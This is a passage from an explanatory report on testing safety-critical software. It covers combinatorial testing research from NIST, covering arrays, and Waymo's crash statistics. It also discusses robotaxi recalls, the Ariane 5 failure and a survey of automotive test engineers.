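Most of a system's inputs may be irrelevant to a given fault. In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began counting how many conditions had to hold at once for a known fault to cause a failure. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Any test that includes both conditions will reveal this fault, whatever the other settings are.

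In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, a web browser and a web server. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) added figures for network security software. The table shows the share of failures triggered by a given number of conditions or fewer.

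| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions. However, the medical figures come from only 109 of the 342 recalls examined, because the other reports did not contain enough detail. If failures with complicated triggers are harder to describe, they are probably more common among the excluded reports. For the browser and the server, some of the highest counts may instead be too high, because the researchers assumed a condition was necessary when a report left this unclear.

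Operating records also include only faults that have caused failures. A fault that needs ten independent conditions, each present in one run in ten, causes a failure once in ten billion runs on average, so it will probably never be recorded. The records are therefore good evidence that few faults need many common conditions, but they provide almost no evidence about faults that need many rare ones. One such fault would hardly matter to a flight system with a target of 10⁻⁹, but a hundred of them would exceed the target tenfold.

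Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that failures may need more conditions as a system matures, because testers and users remove the simple faults first. The network security products fit this idea, since they were already in use and a single condition caused only 17% of their failures. But the medical devices were also in use, and their failures were among the simplest in the table.

### Covering arrays

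If no fault needs more than t conditions to trigger it, a tester only has to include every combination of values for any t factors somewhere in the test set. A list of tests with this property is a covering array. It can be short because each test covers many combinations.

Ten on/off switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings. There are 120 ways to choose three of the switches, and any three have eight possible settings, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test sets all ten switches, so it covers 120 of these combinations, and covering all 960 takes at least eight tests. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in an article also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, print an array that covers them in 13 tests. Each string below is one test, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

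| Test | Switches 1 to 10 | Test | Switches 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000000000 | 8 | 1101001010 |
| 2 | 1111111111 | 9 | 0001110011 |
| 3 | 1110100001 | 10 | 0011001001 |
| 4 | 1011010100 | 11 | 0101100100 |
| 5 | 1000111000 | 12 | 1000000111 |
| 6 | 0110010010 | 13 | 0100011101 |
| 7 | 0010101110 | | |

Suppose a device fails whenever switch 2 is on, switch 5 is off and switch 9 is on. Tests 6 and 8 both have these settings, so both would reveal the fault. Whichever three switches a fault involves, at least one test has the settings that trigger it. But the tests can miss a fault that involves four switches. For example, no test has switches 1 and 2 on and switches 3 and 4 off.

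Thirteen random tests would have an 82% chance of finding the three-switch fault, so in this small example the array mainly adds certainty. With more values per factor, it also saves many tests. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker covered all three-way combinations of ten factors with four values each in 151 tests, whereas random testing needed about 914.

The number of tests needed to cover every t-way combination of n factors with v values each grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Raising t therefore adds far more tests than adding factors does. Twenty factors with five values each have about 10¹⁴ combinations, but 444 tests cover every three-way combination and 3,019 cover every four-way one. For 30 factors, four-way coverage takes 3,749 tests.

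Kuhn, Lei and Kacker tested combinations of inputs to a 12-input module of TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system. Researchers at Siemens had made 41 versions of the module, each with a deliberate fault, such as ">" in place of "≥". Tests covering every pair of input values found 53% of the faults, and tests covering every five-way combination found all of them. Covering all combinations of up to six inputs took 17,000 tests, which ran in a few minutes. The module has only 460,800 possible inputs, so testing them all at that speed would have taken a few hours. Exhaustive testing would have needed the same formal specification, which a model checker used to calculate the correct answers.

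These results weaken the case against systematic testing for factors that stay fixed during a run, such as the operating system, sensor model, road type or category of weather. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but only "within reason" and with no guarantee of finding every defect. Testing only pairs is much weaker. In a study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite, pairwise tests found over 80% of some kinds of bugs but only about half of those in the planning engine and the interfaces.

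### Disturbances that change over time

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their conclusion to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables take a small set of values. Collision avoidance software meets neither condition. For the aircraft example's 300 numbers, each with two possible values, the growth formula suggests that a few dozen tests would cover every combination of values for any three numbers, but three one-second commands seldom make up a manoeuvre.

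If both aircraft turn towards each other for ten seconds while one of them climbs, the encounter fixes 30 numbers, three for each second. An array covering every 30-way combination would need at least 2³⁰ tests, about a billion. The searches of ACAS X found near mid-air collisions with combined causes of this kind. A tester could instead describe each manoeuvre by its type, starting second and duration, which would make the array small again but cover only manoeuvres with the listed shapes.

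Continuous values cause the same difficulty here as with grids. Testers usually divide them into classes and assume that the software responds the same way to every value in a class, but ACAS X may switch from "climb" to "descend" at a value inside a class.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe arrays that cover the order of events. Ten devices can be connected in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests include every possible order of any three devices. They applied this to a laptop system with eight steps, such as starting the computer and connecting five peripherals. About 7,000 orders were valid and distinct, and their plan needed 19 tests. These arrays include each event once and account only for order. Aircraft encounters also depend on timing, since an advisory that arrives a few seconds earlier can prevent a collision.

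### Miles on public roads

A fleet on public roads also samples scenarios at random, but from real traffic instead of a disturbance model. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In 2024, Liu and Feng called evaluating safety over hundreds of millions of miles "impractical and inefficient". Waymo has now driven that far, but as a commercial service, after deciding its cars were safe enough to carry passengers.

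Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The table gives Waymo's benchmark rates, along with crash counts calculated from its percentages. The death rate is the rough US average used earlier, because Waymo does not report deaths separately.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers in 17 million miles |
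|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | about 1,024 | about 183 | 64 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | about 437 | about 80 | 27 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 | 3.6 |
| Death | about 0.01 | about 2.7 | not reported separately | 0.17 |

Injuries and airbag deployments happen often enough to support a statistical claim. A count of 183 has a relative standard error of about 7%, so chance cannot explain an 82% reduction.

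The evidence on serious injuries is thinner but still favourable. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction, estimated at 95%, could lie between 85% and 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks cases as unknown while it waits for the report. Three more confirmed cases would lower the estimate to 90%.

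Waymo says it has not driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths. A fleet with the US average death rate would drive 271.3 million miles without a death about 7% of the time, so even a record with no deaths would fall short of 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's mileage requirement is nevertheless within reach. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added roughly 50 million in three months. At that pace, measuring a death rate near the human average to within 20% would still take about 48 years.

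An operating record gives weaker evidence when it is divided by city or crash type. Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta in September 2025 because it had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 it had driven 8.6 million miles in the city and listed a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have none about 15% of the time. Similarly, Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that is not statistically significant.

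The comparison has other limits. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The cities have little snow. Police records also miss many crashes between human drivers. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look worse than they are on those two measures.

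### What a software update does to the record

Waymo pools the miles from every version of its software and hardware in its totals. It says that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, only the miles since the last change would count.

If Waymo changed its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles at the fleet's recent pace (the last column of the table). That would be enough to judge injuries, since Waymo's average rate implies about 11 injury crashes over that distance, against 64 for human drivers. It would barely be enough for serious injuries, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would get through a month without a serious injury about 3% of the time. A month of driving would provide almost no information about deaths.

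Waymo decides whether to approve a release by testing it against the company's own safety criteria, not by relying on road miles. It uses the road record afterwards to check whether that process works. This is a reasonable use of pooled data, but it assumes that the process will work as well for the next release as it did for earlier ones.

Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis in July 2026. Their software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The recall covers software in use since 23 April, 12 weeks before Zoox filed the report. If an update on that date introduced the fault, the miles Zoox's cars drove before then provide no evidence about it.

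### Two investigated failures

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke apart about 40 seconds into its launch sequence in June 1996. An official inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reconstructed what happened:

1. Two identical units measured the rocket's motion, one as a backup for the other. Both ran software from Ariane 4, including a function that had no use after lift-off but kept running during the first part of the flight.
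2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A number that depended on this speed became too large for the 16-bit format into which the software converted it.
3. The software had no protection against this error. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the air loads tore the rocket apart.

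The engineers had not tested Ariane 5's inertial reference units on its planned trajectory, and had used a substitute for them in full simulations. The inquiry board concluded that a realistic test was possible and would have exposed the fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo classify this as a failure triggered by a single operating condition, a horizontal speed above that of earlier rockets. One simulation of the normal flight with the real units would have been enough, so the number of possible scenarios did not prevent the engineers from finding the fault.

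The second, more recent case is Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, dated 6 May 2026, describes the danger of a car losing control on a flooded road that it cannot cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that a robotaxi that meets standing water on a higher-speed road slows down but may continue into the water instead of stopping. The recall followed an incident of this kind. Regulators estimate that all the recalled vehicles have the defect, as one would expect when a whole fleet runs similar software. The recall applies to the system as it was before Waymo made operational changes on 20 April.

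The recall shows that Waymo's testing had not led it to correct this behaviour before the cars were in service. It does not show whether the company never tested a flooded fast road or tested one and missed the danger. Like the failures in NIST's records, this one involves only a few conditions. A covering array would have paired "fast road" with "impassable water", but only if a tester had thought to include impassable water among its values.

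Waymo filed another recall in July 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars driving at speed through freeway construction zones. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so its low crash rate on other roads could not have revealed this problem.

The conditions that cause a failure are sometimes hard to name. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers Avride's driving system, which may steer wrongly "with high confidence" because of "scenario-dependent constraints". NHTSA opened its investigation after 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026.

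A single failure proves that a combination of disturbances can occur and that the system can fail under it, but it does not give a failure rate. It also makes the fault look easier to find than it was, because investigators know which conditions mattered, while testers had to pick them out of thousands of candidates.

### Test engineers at a car maker

Song and colleagues asked 21 practitioners who test automated cars about their main difficulties. All 21 were at one established car company, which the researchers do not name. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars.

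Four of the practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing. Five practitioners, including only one of those four, rated the questions from 1 to 5. Song and colleagues searched for research on the two highest-rated questions, narrowed 1,389 papers to 17, and presented a summary of each of the 17 to all 21 practitioners. The practitioners judged whether the methods would suit their company but did not try them.

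The two highest-rated questions, at 4.40 each, concerned end-to-end systems, in which machine learning handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. One was how this design changes testing, and the other was how to argue that testing of such a system is complete. The credibility of simulations came next, at 4.20, while handling an infinite number of possible scenarios received 3.20. With five raters, the gap between 3.20 and 4.40 is six points in total, so the ranking is weak evidence about the industry. It does suggest that these engineers worry at least as much about whether simulated results are believable as about how many scenarios there are.

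The practitioners still saw the number of dimensions as a serious obstacle. They said that even simple driving situations need many parameters, and that the papers often don't make clear which ones a method varies or how it handles the curse of dimensionality. They already used techniques like subset simulation, but said the key limitation was high-dimensional scenario spaces.

Sixteen of the 17 papers cover generating dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses completeness. Its method starts from a driving skill such as changing lanes, finds examples in recorded traffic, models how their parameters vary together and generates plausible variations. The practitioners found it highly relevant to their work, but they did not know how much coverage to aim for or how much they could achieve. They also pointed out that the parameters depend on one another in complicated ways. The search covered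 only end-to-end systems, so it may have missed work on completeness for other designs.

The practitioners also liked methods that choose a smaller number of tests more carefully. One method holds the less important parameters fixed so that the search can concentrate on the influential ones. Another uses braking distances and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situation that a car could still handle, and tests the car in that situation. The practitioners considered such cases valuable because differences between systems show most clearly near the limit. They were more sceptical of searches that reward any broken rule, such as speeding, because the resulting scenarios may be unrealistic.

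A more basic obstacle was that many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its tools cannot freely modify. The company would need to improve its tools before it could use some forms of guided search.

In one of the papers, a printed pattern on a pedestrian's shirt misleads the driving system. The practitioners had also seen ordinary clothing cause similar trouble, when its colour blended into the background and the system missed part or all of the person.
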